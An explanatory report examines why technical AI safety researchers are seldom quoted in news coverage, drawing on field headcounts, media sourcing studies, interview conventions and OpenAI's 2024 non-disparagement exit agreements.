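# Why working AI safety researchers are rarely quoted in the press

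## Who these researchers are and how a quote gets into a news story

AI safety researchers do technical work to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and to find out when those systems do not. For years, journalists writing about the dangers of AI have quoted chief executives, famous academics and campaigners more often than these researchers, even when the story depends on an experiment the researchers ran. This pattern weakened in autumn 2026, when a number of researchers spoke out and news outlets reported them widely. Where these researchers work and how newsrooms get quotes partly explain why the pattern lasted so long and how far it still holds.

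A working safety researcher is someone whose current job is technical research on making AI systems safe, at a company, institute, university or government body. The work includes alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model as it produces an answer) and evaluations (testing a model for dangerous abilities or conduct). An engineer who resigns from a safety team and then gives interviews no longer counts by the time the story appears, unless they have taken a similar job. Jacob Hilton, who spoke to a reporter for Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, left OpenAI in 2023 but now runs the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that does theoretical safety research, and so still counts. A chief executive who once published on safety does not count, nor does a lobbyist for stricter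 laws or a retired professor who warns about extinction. These people may know the subject well, but their positions allow or even require them to talk to the press.

### Where they work and how many there are

Much safety research now happens outside universities, in large part because of money. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, took more than 100,000 specialised chips in 2025, according to the magazine Transformer, far more than a computer science department can afford. The companies that build these models, known as frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also keep their best models closed, so a researcher who wants to study one in depth has a reason to join the company that made it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers are drawn to the companies for this reason, although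 access varies even inside them. Others choose nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which offer more freedom and depend largely on donors worried about AI. Governments also hire researchers, and the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff.

The most detailed public count is Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, published that September. McAleese looked at the staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research of 70 organisations, and made what he called an intuitive guess at how many people each had working full-time on technical safety. His total for organisations still active was 604, about twice his estimate for 2022, though some of the rise comes from organisations missing from the earlier list. He estimated 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI, 50 at the UK institute and 31 at METR, a nonprofit that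 tests companies' models. Readers objected that the company figures looked too low, and McAleese conceded that they might be.

Other counts are higher. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, puts the number at roughly 373 out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. The counts of 15 and 200 almost certainly cover different jobs. McAleese counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, while the column's definition is unclear and may include staff who write usage policies or look for misuse. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives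 an estimate of "a few thousand", but that covers everyone working on major AI risks, including policy staff.

Publications also suggest a larger pool of researchers. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of accepted papers at AI research venues, found 1,282 on safety in 2025, up from 34 in 2020. Many of their authors presumably spend most of the year on other work and aren't included in any headcount, so six hundred is best read as a minimum.

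The uncertainty matters for press coverage because it affects the estimate of how many of these researchers work behind a corporate press office. On McAleese's figures, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employ about one in seven of the field. If the 373 replaces McAleese's count for those labs, the share rises to about two in five. The field's size alone cannot explain the shortage of quotes, since reporters constantly quote the handful of chief executives at the frontier labs.

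### From the reporter's call to the printed sentence

Suppose a company releases a model one morning with a long safety report, and a reporter has until five o'clock to explain one alarming experiment in it. The best person to ask is someone who ran the experiment.

Deadlines are the first thing that keeps researchers out of a story. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports local groups in a philanthropic movement that also funds much of the safety field. It advises group organisers not to answer a journalist off the cuff and to find out more about the project first, but still to reply quickly. This is sensible advice but hard to follow in an afternoon. A researcher who is in meetings until four, or who wants to reread the data before commenting, is left out of the story without having declined to comment.

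The reporter then chooses whom to call. Reporters in a hurry tend to go back to people who answered last time and whose names readers recognise. McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide for NPR's audience, opens with portraits of a chief executive, a White House official, the political strategist Steve Bannon and three well-known scientists. A researcher the reporter doesn't think of is passed over at this stage and will not find out.

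If the call does reach someone at a frontier lab, that person will usually pass it to the press office, which decides whether employees may answer journalists' questions. The office may agree, offer an executive in the researcher's place, send a written statement, or let the deadline pass. University researchers and staff of small nonprofits can more often decide for themselves.

A source and a reporter should agree on the terms of an interview before it starts. If they don't, most journalists will treat whatever they hear as on the record, as PR News' *What is off the record* explains. A source who asks for different terms afterwards depends on the reporter's goodwill.

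| Terms | What the reporter may print | How the story describes the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | The words | By name |
| On background | The words | By an agreed description, such as "a researcher at the company" |
| Deep background | The information | No attribution |
| Off the record | Nothing from the conversation | No attribution |

In practice, even experienced journalists disagree about what these phrases mean, so the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* tells reporters to spell out any deal in plain language. It also tells them never to start by offering anonymity, so a researcher who wants it will usually have to ask.

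Speaking on background, without being named, may protect a nervous researcher less than they hope. The Associated Press, a news agency whose stories run in thousands of outlets, restricts the use of unnamed sources. Under AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, a reporter needs a good reason to use unnamed material and should describe the source as specifically as possible. The material must also be information, not opinion or speculation. Much of what a safety researcher has to offer is judgement, for example that a test was too easy or that a safeguard will fail against a stronger model. An AP reporter may be unable to use such a judgement from an unnamed person because it risks counting as opinion. The description of the source could also help identify the researcher, since in a team of forty, "a person who worked on the test" may fit only three people.

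Speaking off the record protects a researcher's words better than the information in them. According to a journalism textbook from Oxford University Press, reporters sometimes use such remarks as leads to other sources, and AP allows its staff to pursue the information elsewhere and get it on the record. A researcher who mentions a problem in confidence may therefore later see it reported and attributed to someone else. Some researchers decline to talk once they see these terms.

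The interview might last half an hour. The researcher spends much of it explaining the subject, because the reporter may have first learned of it that morning. Researchers also tend to qualify what they say. They might explain, for example, that a result held for some models and some prompts, and that the team is unsure why. The reporter needs a sentence that readers can understand without hearing the rest of the interview. If the researcher never says one, the reporter may draw on the interview throughout the article without quoting the researcher.

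The reporter keeps one or two sentences from that half hour, usually a verdict or a vivid comparison, and paraphrases the method. An editor then shortens the piece and may cut the quote, perhaps because a better-known person said much the same thing. Sources seldom see the story before it appears, and some publications forbid reporters to show them even their own quotes. Mistakes made this late are hard to fix, since newsrooms dislike printing corrections. Readers see only the names left in the story and, at most, a note that the company declined to comment.

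### Four kinds of attributed words

All these steps produce an interview quote, which is a person's answer to a reporter's question. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, got one for Axios: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

Other coverage of the same event drew on social media posts. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported the worries that Coxon had posted on X the day before. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied in agreement with Coxon. A public reply can put a working safety researcher in the news without an interview or negotiated terms. The researcher chooses the wording,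 but the reporter chooses which part to print, and nobody has asked a follow-up question. This works best for people who post under their own names, because AP bars its reporters from quoting posts whose author's real identity is unknown.

A company statement usually comes from the press office in writing, and reporters attribute it to the company or a spokesperson. Even if researchers supplied every fact in it, the statement is evidence only of the company's position, and a reader cannot tell whether the safety team would have put things the same way.

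An unnamed source is a person who spoke on background. Transformer quotes a former OpenAI employee who asked for anonymity out of concern about professional retaliation. The employee recalled the company's review of research papers as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. The reason for anonymity and the link to OpenAI help readers judge the claim, but readers can't check it or find out whether the same person is the "former employee" in another outlet's story. A count of people named in the news would miss this source and would include Hubinger's reply as though a reporter had called.

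A researcher can also be widely read but seldom interviewed. Safety researchers publish fast, on preprint servers and on LessWrong, a forum where many of them discuss unfinished work. Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that by the time a big machine-learning paper reaches a conference, people have usually seen it on Twitter. A reporter may take most of a story's facts from such a paper but make only one phone call, to someone who had no part in it.

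### What silence can mean

When a story about an experiment quotes none of the people who ran it, an employer's rule may have kept them from answering the reporter. Without such a rule, they may still have been afraid to talk, like the former OpenAI employee who didn't want to be named even after leaving the company. The reporter may also never have called them, and some researchers prefer not to talk to the press.

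Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, describes that preference in *Talking to journalists*. People around Grace commonly regard reporters as dangerous and best avoided. Grace has spoken to perhaps hundreds of them and recalls about two cases of coverage that felt unfair or unfriendly. But this is one person's experience, and Grace declines to recommend talking to reporters to others, adding that it might be different for someone with more to hide. Employees of a frontier lab usually have more to hide, since their work involves trade secrets and unreleased models.

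The causes also reinforce one another. The former OpenAI employee said that people who expected the company to block a paper wondered why they should spend time on the project. The same could easily happen with press requests. A researcher who expects a refusal may stop forwarding them, and a reporter who has twice had no answer may stop calling. There would then be no refusal on record, and the published stories would look the same as if the researcher had never wanted to speak. Telling these cases apart takes evidence from outside the news stories, such as a contract, a written policy, or the account of somebody who asked for permission.

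## Who is quoted in AI news, and why the same names recur

Media researchers have been counting the sources in AI news since at least 2018. People from companies are usually the largest group after the journalists themselves, and a very small number of academics get most of the academic mentions. None of these counts separates safety researchers from other experts, so the evidence about safety researchers is indirect.

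### How much of the news comes from companies

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen for the Reuters Institute at Oxford University, examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream UK outlets. People from industry made up 33% of the unique sources, and academics about 17%. Nielsen later wrote in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60% of the articles dealt with a company's product, initiative or announcement. A story about a product launch needs a source from the company, so much of the gap between industry and academia probably came from what newsrooms chose to cover.

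Canadian newspapers also tended to cover AI as a business story. Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, in *Entraîner l'actualité*, studied the French- and English-language press from 2012 to 2021 and interviewed 14 journalists. Nearly 45% of the French-language coverage ran in the business pages, and one of the journalists confirmed that newsrooms treat technology largely as a business subject. Gadgets, self-driving cars and other applications got more attention than technical or social detail. A business reporter's regular contacts are executives, investors and analysts, and few of them could explain why a safety test failed.

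Both studies are dated, since they end before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Among the newer counts, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) reports the highest share for companies. In a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024, 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. The remaining third came from government, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Barakat doesn't say how many articles were in the sample, and a few big company stories can change the result for three months of one newspaper.

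The largest of the newer studies covers 37,954 articles from 2018 to 2024 in eight newspapers in Italy, Spain, the UK and the US. *Supplementary Materials for 'Echoes of influence'* (García-García, Chaqués-Bonafont and Fernández-i-Marín, 2026) explains that the researchers used a language model to list every organisation mentioned in each article. Companies and other economic actors appeared in roughly 85% of the articles. That figure looks worse than Barakat's, but it is a much weaker measure because it includes articles that mention a company such as Google only in passing.

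British and American newspapers gave more space to academics, campaign groups and trade unions than Italian and Spanish ones did, because they more often ran stories with several sources. If the same holds for AI safety researchers, their chance of being quoted depends heavily on whether the reporter has time to call a second source.

Carrer and Chiusi (2026) look more closely at one of those countries in *Media representation of AI in Italy*. They read 563 articles published between May and mid-August 2024 in the print editions of four leading Italian dailies, and concluded that the coverage favoured business elites and big technology companies. They give no percentages by type of source, but they do describe how the newspapers handled risk. The newspapers illustrated benefits with named products and case studies, usually relying on the word of the firm that made them. They presented risks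 as hypothetical or philosophical, such as the domination of humans by machines, when a safety researcher could have told them about risks that had been measured.

Two other studies make it less clear that industry leads AI coverage. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues checked the complaint that business dominates AI news. They collected 905 articles about text-generating AI, published between November 2022 and April 2024 in ten German newspapers and magazines. Software picked out the personal names, and a coder classified everyone quoted. Business accounted for 375 of the 1,247 appearances by people talking about language models, science for 372, and politicians for about 12%.

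*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) found a gap almost as narrow. The study covered 1,588 articles published between November 2020 and November 2022 in a quality paper and a tabloid in each of Switzerland, Germany, the UK and the US. Coders recorded who put forward each interpretation of AI, for example that it will eliminate jobs or that nobody knows how well it works. Journalists supplied 62.6% of these interpretations, economic actors 13.4% and scientists 11.5%. Excluding journalists, economic actors supplied about 36% and scientists about 31%.

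| Count | News covered | Unit counted | Companies | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six UK outlets, eight months, published 2018 | Unique sources | 33% | 17% |
| Zai and colleagues | Eight papers in four countries, 2020–2022 | Interpretations of AI, leaving out journalists' own | 36% | 31% |
| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German papers, 2022–2024 | Appearances by people quoted on language models | 30% | 30% |
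| Barakat | New York Times, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Part of the other 33% |

Some of the spread is probably real. The German sample contains only stories about text-generating AI, a subject on which every university has someone who can comment, whereas the New York Times covers the American technology companies closely as businesses. But the results also depend on method. When Zai and colleagues analysed the articles with software instead of human coders, politicians jumped to first place with 32.8%, and scientists (20.8%) overtook economic actors (18.6%). The software counted anyone who was the subject of a sentence, including people the reporter wrote about but didn't quote. We can therefore conclude very little from a gap of two or three points between business and science, but the gaps in the British and New York Times data are much wider.

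All of these studies use data older than their publication dates suggest. Even in those published in 2026, the data end in 2024, so there is no count of who was quoted in autumn 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic went viral, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* recounts.

### Where a safety researcher would fall in these counts

Most of the studies sort people by employer, which spreads safety researchers across the categories. An interpretability researcher at Anthropic would go into Barakat's "commercial tech" group along with the chief executive and the head of sales. Someone at the UK AI Security Institute would count as government, and someone at METR as civil society. García-García and colleagues listed only organisations, so a quote from a safety researcher at OpenAI would count as a mention of OpenAI.

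Lüders and colleagues came closest to a useful distinction, because they also coded whether speakers could build AI applications, studied and explained how the technology works, or judged its consequences. Among the speakers they classed as experts, builders made 301 appearances, people commenting on consequences made 182, and explainers made 150. The team concluded that independent assessment of how the technology works was scarce.

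Safety research is mostly explanation and testing, so it ought to belong with those 150, but the coding rules may place it elsewhere. The team's instructions give the example of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who counts as an expert in developing or researching language models because Google develops them, whatever he says in the quote. A Google DeepMind researcher who studies how models work internally would very likely get the same code. A university researcher who warned of a disaster might count as a commentator on consequences. The coders also excluded from the experts anyone who only revealed inside information, such as a whistleblower, which could rule out a safety researcher who told a reporter about a failed test.

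The German data suggest that university safety researchers could have made up only a small share of the people quoted. Explainers account for 150 appearances, about 12% of the total, and they would have included other computer scientists who told newspapers how chatbots work. Some safety specialists may also have been counted among the commentators, but it seems unlikely that they were a large presence in the German press of those years.

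The counts reveal almost nothing about how often the press quotes researchers inside companies. If 67% of the people quoted in a newspaper come from the technology industry, they could be mostly executives or mostly engineers. One clue comes from the German study, in which Elon Musk appeared 33 times and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, 32 times. If the coder classified both as business, the two men account for more than one in six of all business appearances. But between July and September 2023, more than half of the businesspeople spoke as users of AI or as people affected by it, with no special knowledge of how it works.

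When nearly two-thirds of the interpretations in a sample are the reporters' own, some may draw on safety research without naming the researchers, so a count of speakers would miss them.

### A few academics, most of the mentions

The evidence that the same names recur is strongest for university scientists. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, published in 2019 as a follow-up to the British study, searched for the 150 most-cited AI academics in the UK and the 150 most-cited in the US. The search covered 34 British and 80 American news outlets back to 1980 and looked for each name together with words related to AI. The ten most-mentioned academics in each country accounted for 76.9% of mentions in the UK and 70% in the US. More than half of the academics in each country had no mentions.

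The team found no statistical relationship between how often other scholars cited someone and how often the press mentioned them. Twelve people had more than 30 press mentions each. Together they had 64.1% of all the mentions in the study and 5.9% of the academic citations. Two of them were philosophers.

A connection to a company was the best predictor of how often an academic was mentioned. Only 49 of the 300 academics had one, but they received 64.8% of the mentions. The team's statistical model estimated that academics with company connections received about 35 times as many mentions as other academics in the UK and 21 times as many in the US, though both estimates are very uncertain. The companies' publicity must explain part of this. Being well known may also have led to company connections, because technology companies were hiring prominent academics at the time, often while letting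 them keep their university posts. One British journalist complained that every academic in the field ended up at DeepMind.

The search counted mentions, so a profile of a professor or a story about a new appointment weighs as much as a quote. It also began with people with academic email addresses, so it left out anyone who worked only for a company or a nonprofit.

Repetition is milder across everyone whom reporters quote. Lüders and colleagues described the speakers in German newspapers in 2023 as rather dispersed, because only 145 people, or 17%, appeared in more than one article. But their numbers can also be read as showing that repeat speakers account for a large share of appearances. They imply about 850 people in all, most of whom appeared once, so the 145 must have supplied roughly 540 of the 1,247 appearances, a little over two in five.

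Which AI experts newspapers mention depends partly on where their readers live. Dandurand and colleagues found that in Canada, English-language newspapers mentioned Geoffrey Hinton more often and French-language newspapers Yoshua Bengio. Both are pioneers of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, with comparable scientific reputations. Hinton worked in Toronto and Bengio in French-speaking Montreal, so each group of newspapers seems to have favoured the famous scientist who was closer and spoke its readers' language.

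### Why reporters go back to the same people

Technology journalists told the Reuters Institute that they return to the same sources because finding a new one takes time, and the new person may not say anything usable. On a tight deadline, someone who recently gave a quick and interesting quote is a safer choice. One reporter said that once you find somebody with "a plausible manner" who speaks well, "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long". Another worked for an outlet that had begun to track the gender of its sources because reporters always end up going back to certain people.

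Journalists multiply the effect by copying one another. They watch other outlets for stories and sources, and some admitted to reusing quotes from them. A tabloid reporter described rewriting information that someone else had gathered, and called this close to stealing. One good interview can therefore get the same person quoted in several articles without another phone call, while a researcher who missed that interview is left out of all of them.

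Reporters also return to the same people because their credentials are easy to check. Lüders and colleagues cite earlier research which found that most people who write AI news lack sufficient knowledge of the technology, and a reporter in that position can't easily judge whether a safety paper is any good. A professorship, a major prize or the title of chief executive takes a minute to confirm, and an editor will accept it without discussion. Many researchers at the frontier labs are called "member of technical staff", and an outsider can't tell from that job title whether someone leads a team or joined recently. Their best-known work may be a preprint or a post on LessWrong, and the reporter would have to call other specialists to find out whether it is sound.

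The media scholar Daniel Nölleke, whose work Lüders and colleagues draw on, has studied what makes an expert appealing to journalists. The qualities include reliability, prominence, status, attractiveness and a concise way of speaking. Expertise itself gets only a short mention, perhaps partly because reporters take basic competence for granted once someone has the right title, and then choose among the competent on other grounds.

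Familiar names also save space. A reporter can introduce Altman in three words, but has to give an unknown researcher's employer, role and a reason for readers to care, all in a story of perhaps 600 words. Reporters at tabloids and online outlets told the Reuters Institute that they also had traffic targets to meet. They described returning to reliable topics rather than reliable people, but the same pressure presumably favours headlines that name Musk.

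An executive's remark can be the entire story. Bode (2026), in *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, uses that phrase for articles that repeat a business leader's claim with no context or challenge. Bode writes as a critic of the American press, so the piece is better as a description of the genre than as evidence of how common it is. Such articles are easy to produce, because when an executive posts a prediction or says something on a podcast, the reporter has a headline and a quote without calling anyone. A working researcher almost never makes news just by having an opinion.

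Coverage also depends on who asks for it. One British journalist estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Companies employ people to write such emails and offer speakers. Most university press offices can't match them, and a safety nonprofit with thirty staff is even less able to.

Organisations that make press work part of their job can get around this. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the big technology companies, lists its media appearances on its *Press* page. The page shows six items from 27 October to 10 November 2026, in outlets including WIRED, NPR and Politico Pro. Five of the items each feature a different staff member, on subjects ranging from data centres to the climate. The list leaves out enquiries that led to no coverage, but it suggests that a reporter who calls AI Now will find someone ready to discuss almost any current AI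 story. Only one of the five, the chief AI scientist Heidy Khlaaf, appears with a scientific title. WIRED included Khlaaf among ten experts in an article on AI safety, and according to the institute's summary, Khlaaf separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". So a newsroom can quote a safety expert who rejects the fear of extinction that brought many safety researchers into the field.

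Labels affect how much weight a quote carries. In the New York Times sample, Barakat noticed that several articles called people from the industry "AI experts", while a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, was called an "outside expert". One article reported that "civil society groups and academics" were warning about regulation without naming any of them. Barakat also found that people from outside the industry usually appeared as sceptics, whatever they had said. Many safety researchers are neither enthusiasts nor sceptics, because they think the technology works extremely well and are worried for that reason.

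The Reuters Institute's researchers attributed most of the concentration to journalists' habits, although they accepted that some scientists hesitate to talk to the press. Their conclusion applies to academics, who can usually speak to reporters without permission. It doesn't necessarily apply to staff at frontier labs, where a reporter who looks beyond the usual names might still get no further than the press office.

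### The case for quoting famous academics

There are good reasons to quote the well-known professors. They know a great deal about AI, and the Reuters Institute's researchers said they were not criticising the scientists who appear in the news. Some of the professors see commenting in public as a duty. Michael Wooldridge, then head of computer science at Oxford, told the researchers that part of the role was now "to be a commentator on what's going on in AI". David Hogg of the University of Leeds wanted to give people an accurate picture of the technology's limits. In the articles that Zai and colleagues analysed, both the human coders and the software linked scientists with passages about uncertainty and technical flaws, which company spokespeople tend to leave out.

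Famous academics are also freer to speak. A tenured professor can criticise a company without losing their job, and a retired one has even less to lose. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. A reporter who needs a frank answer on deadline has good reason to call an academic like this before someone whose employer must approve every interview.

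However, the argument from independence is weaker than it looks. Nine of the twelve academics who featured most in the 2019 study had strong ties to industry, so many of the professors reporters treated as outside voices had a stake in the companies' success. The study ended before the current generation of models, and the proportions may have changed since.

Expertise in AI is also different from expertise in AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the research may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to read it. Either way, a reporter who calls an eminent AI scientist about a safety experiment may get the view of someone who has never followed the subject, and readers will have no way to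 tell.

The two groups also overlap. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded a university centre for research on safe AI. He is among the most famous AI academics and also fits the definition of a working safety researcher. Anyone counting well-known professors and safety researchers separately would have to decide where to put people like him, and in a small sample that choice could noticeably change the result.

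### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it by the time it came out, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of three frontier labs: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Most of the others were researchers and engineers whom hardly any newspaper reader would have recognised.

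Reporters had very little to explain in this statement, because it contained no experiment, forecast or argument, and the idea that AI might wipe out humanity was already old. The news was that the heads of the companies building the technology had signed it, along with two of the scientists who had made the technology possible. So the famous signatories belonged in the first paragraph of a news story. Specialists also emphasize who signed; *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, for example, introduces the signatories as "many of the most notable scientists and figures in AI".

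This makes the statement a poor test of whether reporters overlook working researchers, but it does illustrate how fame decides what counts as news. If the executives and prizewinners among the 350 signatories had not signed, the statement would have been just as true or false, but few editors would have run it. The unknown signatories received hardly any attention themselves, although their concern received a great deal.

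Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 350 signatories were working safety researchers and that a reporter named five signatories at random. About 46% of such stories would name no safety researchers, even without any preference for famous names. If six reporters each chose separately in this way, there would be less than a 1% chance that none of them named a safety researcher, so that result would be hard to attribute to chance. But reporters copy from one another, so six stories with the same five names may reflect a single choice.

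The organisers also do some of the choosing before a reporter sees the list. Two months earlier, an open letter had called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. In their reference list, Lüders and colleagues cite it under eight names and give the other 33,706 signatories only as a number. The eight are three AI academics (Bengio, Russell and Bart Selman), two men who were running technology companies (Musk and Emad Mostaque), Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the politician Andrew Yang. Russell is the only one whose main work at the time was clearly AI safety. Although this is a bibliography rather than a news story, a reporter on deadline also starts at the top of a long list.

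In the German study, ordinary users and people affected by the technology were the largest group in press articles during the first months of ChatGPT. In April 2023, after that letter, people who could build AI systems took the lead with 35.1% of appearances, followed by commentators on AI's consequences with 18.3%, while users fell to 15.3%. Lüders and colleagues think the letter may have caused this short-lived shift, but their only evidence is the timing. If they are right, a public warning about safety brought more experts into the news, and the largest group of them were people who build the systems.

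## OpenAI's exit agreements and the law on speaking out

In May 2024, journalists badly wanted to hear from people who had left OpenAI, but hardly any of them would talk, so reporters' habits cannot explain the silence. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had just resigned as joint leaders of the company's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. For several days Leike's only public explanation was "I resigned." On 17 May, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper (2024) attributed the silence to OpenAI's exit papers, which forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives.

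### What a leaver had to sign

The main document was a general release, in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the company. OpenAI's version also contained a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism even when it rests on public facts, and a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids revealing confidential information. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post, reproduces some of the wording, under which the signer agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party and accepted liability for all damage a breach might cause the company.

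The signer also promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever", and according to Piper, even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. A former employee therefore couldn't tell a reporter that an agreement kept them from talking. It was safer to decline without giving a reason, which looked the same as having no complaints. The secrecy also kept many people still at the company from learning the terms they would face when they left.

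OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, or part-ownership of the company. Equity vests once an employee has worked long enough to own it outright, and people usually regard vested equity as pay they have already received. Companies normally offer extra money for a departing employee's silence, but OpenAI offered nothing extra and threatened to take vested equity away from anyone who refused to stay silent. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual".

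OpenAI's equity rules gave departing employees 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven. When one employee asked for another week to read them, a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another former employee rejected the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, warning that anyone who didn't sign would be barred from future tender offers, the organised events where staff of a private company can sell their shares. The employee would still own the equity but might never be able to sell it.

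A lawyer who drafts employment contracts told Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Fallout*, 2024) that people who receive equity should expect to sign a non-disparagement clause, but that a seven-day deadline was unacceptable and 21 days was more typical.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", and refused to sign the exit papers. His vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times story republished by the NZ Herald. Kokotajlo said it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. By these figures, the family would have had about $2 million if he signed, and about $300,000 if he refused and OpenAI carried out its threat to take the equity.

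Kokotajlo's refusal to sign the exit agreement preserved less of his freedom to speak than the price of refusing suggests. The confidentiality duties he had accepted when he joined OpenAI applied whether or not he signed, so refusing protected only his freedom to make criticisms that did not depend on inside information.

| Position | Free to criticise OpenAI using public facts? | Free to reveal confidential information? |
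|---|---|---|
| Current employee | The exit agreement doesn't apply, but the employer may object | No |
| Left and signed | No, for life | No |
| Left and refused to sign | Yes | No |
| Left, signed and later obtained a release | Yes | No |

A leaver also had to guess whether OpenAI would carry out the threat. Someone with $1.7 million in equity who thought they had a one in four chance of losing it faced an expected loss of $425,000. In return they kept the right to make criticisms, though a commenter on Mowshowitz's post pointed out that very few people might care about them. Most of the benefit of a frank interview goes to the public, but the leaver would have borne the whole loss. They had perhaps a week to decide and could not find out what earlier leavers had done.

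Signing was also risky because the liability was unlimited. Under the agreement's terms, a critical blog post could have cost its author more than they owned. A METR researcher who had signed commented on the LessWrong post that, according to later legal advice, the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. But few people can get such advice within seven days, and even an unenforceable clause can still discourage someone from talking to a reporter.

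Even Kokotajlo was not eager for interviews at first. That spring he wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in the future, but did not yet know what he would say and was a bit scared of media attention.

### How OpenAI backed down

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the provision and wrote that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

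Documents that Vox published on 22 May made Altman's account harder to believe. A letter with Kwon's signature told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their equity. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the holding company that handles the equity. Those papers gave OpenAI several ways to cancel former employees' shares or block their sale.

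OpenAI then said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the old ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual clause also forbids the company from criticising the employee. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that some key people had negotiated such terms. If so, the release would not have covered some of the former staff whom reporters most wanted to hear from.

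People who were released from the agreement were not always sure what they could say. A commenter on the LessWrong post who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 described an email that lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret. The commenter therefore could not explain why they hadn't criticised OpenAI before, and asked the company for permission to mention the agreement. Other emails said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Mowshowitz doubted that this was legally binding, and noted that OpenAI still controlled who could sell shares. A company spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change.

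The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 former employees might have signed. By early June, only five had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. Others may have received the email and seen no reason to announce it, or may have thought they still weren't allowed to.

### The complaint to the securities regulator and the "Right to Warn" letter

Some whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) summarises a Washington Post report on their letter, which became public that July. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised employees for raising concerns with federal regulators, and that the company had required staff to give up their right to a whistleblower's reward. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected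 disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The complaint concerned the right to talk to officials, so even if it had fully succeeded, it would not have given anyone a right to talk to journalists.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on 4 June 2024, asked AI companies to abandon any agreement that forbids criticism about risk and to stop using vested equity to punish such criticism. It also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body.

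Two of the letter's four demands dealt with speaking in public. It asked companies to let current and former staff raise concerns about risk with the public, provided that trade secrets stay protected. It also asked them not to retaliate against anyone who reveals confidential information about risk after other channels have failed. The signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate internal or official process once one exists, but argued that employees should remain free to go to the public until then.

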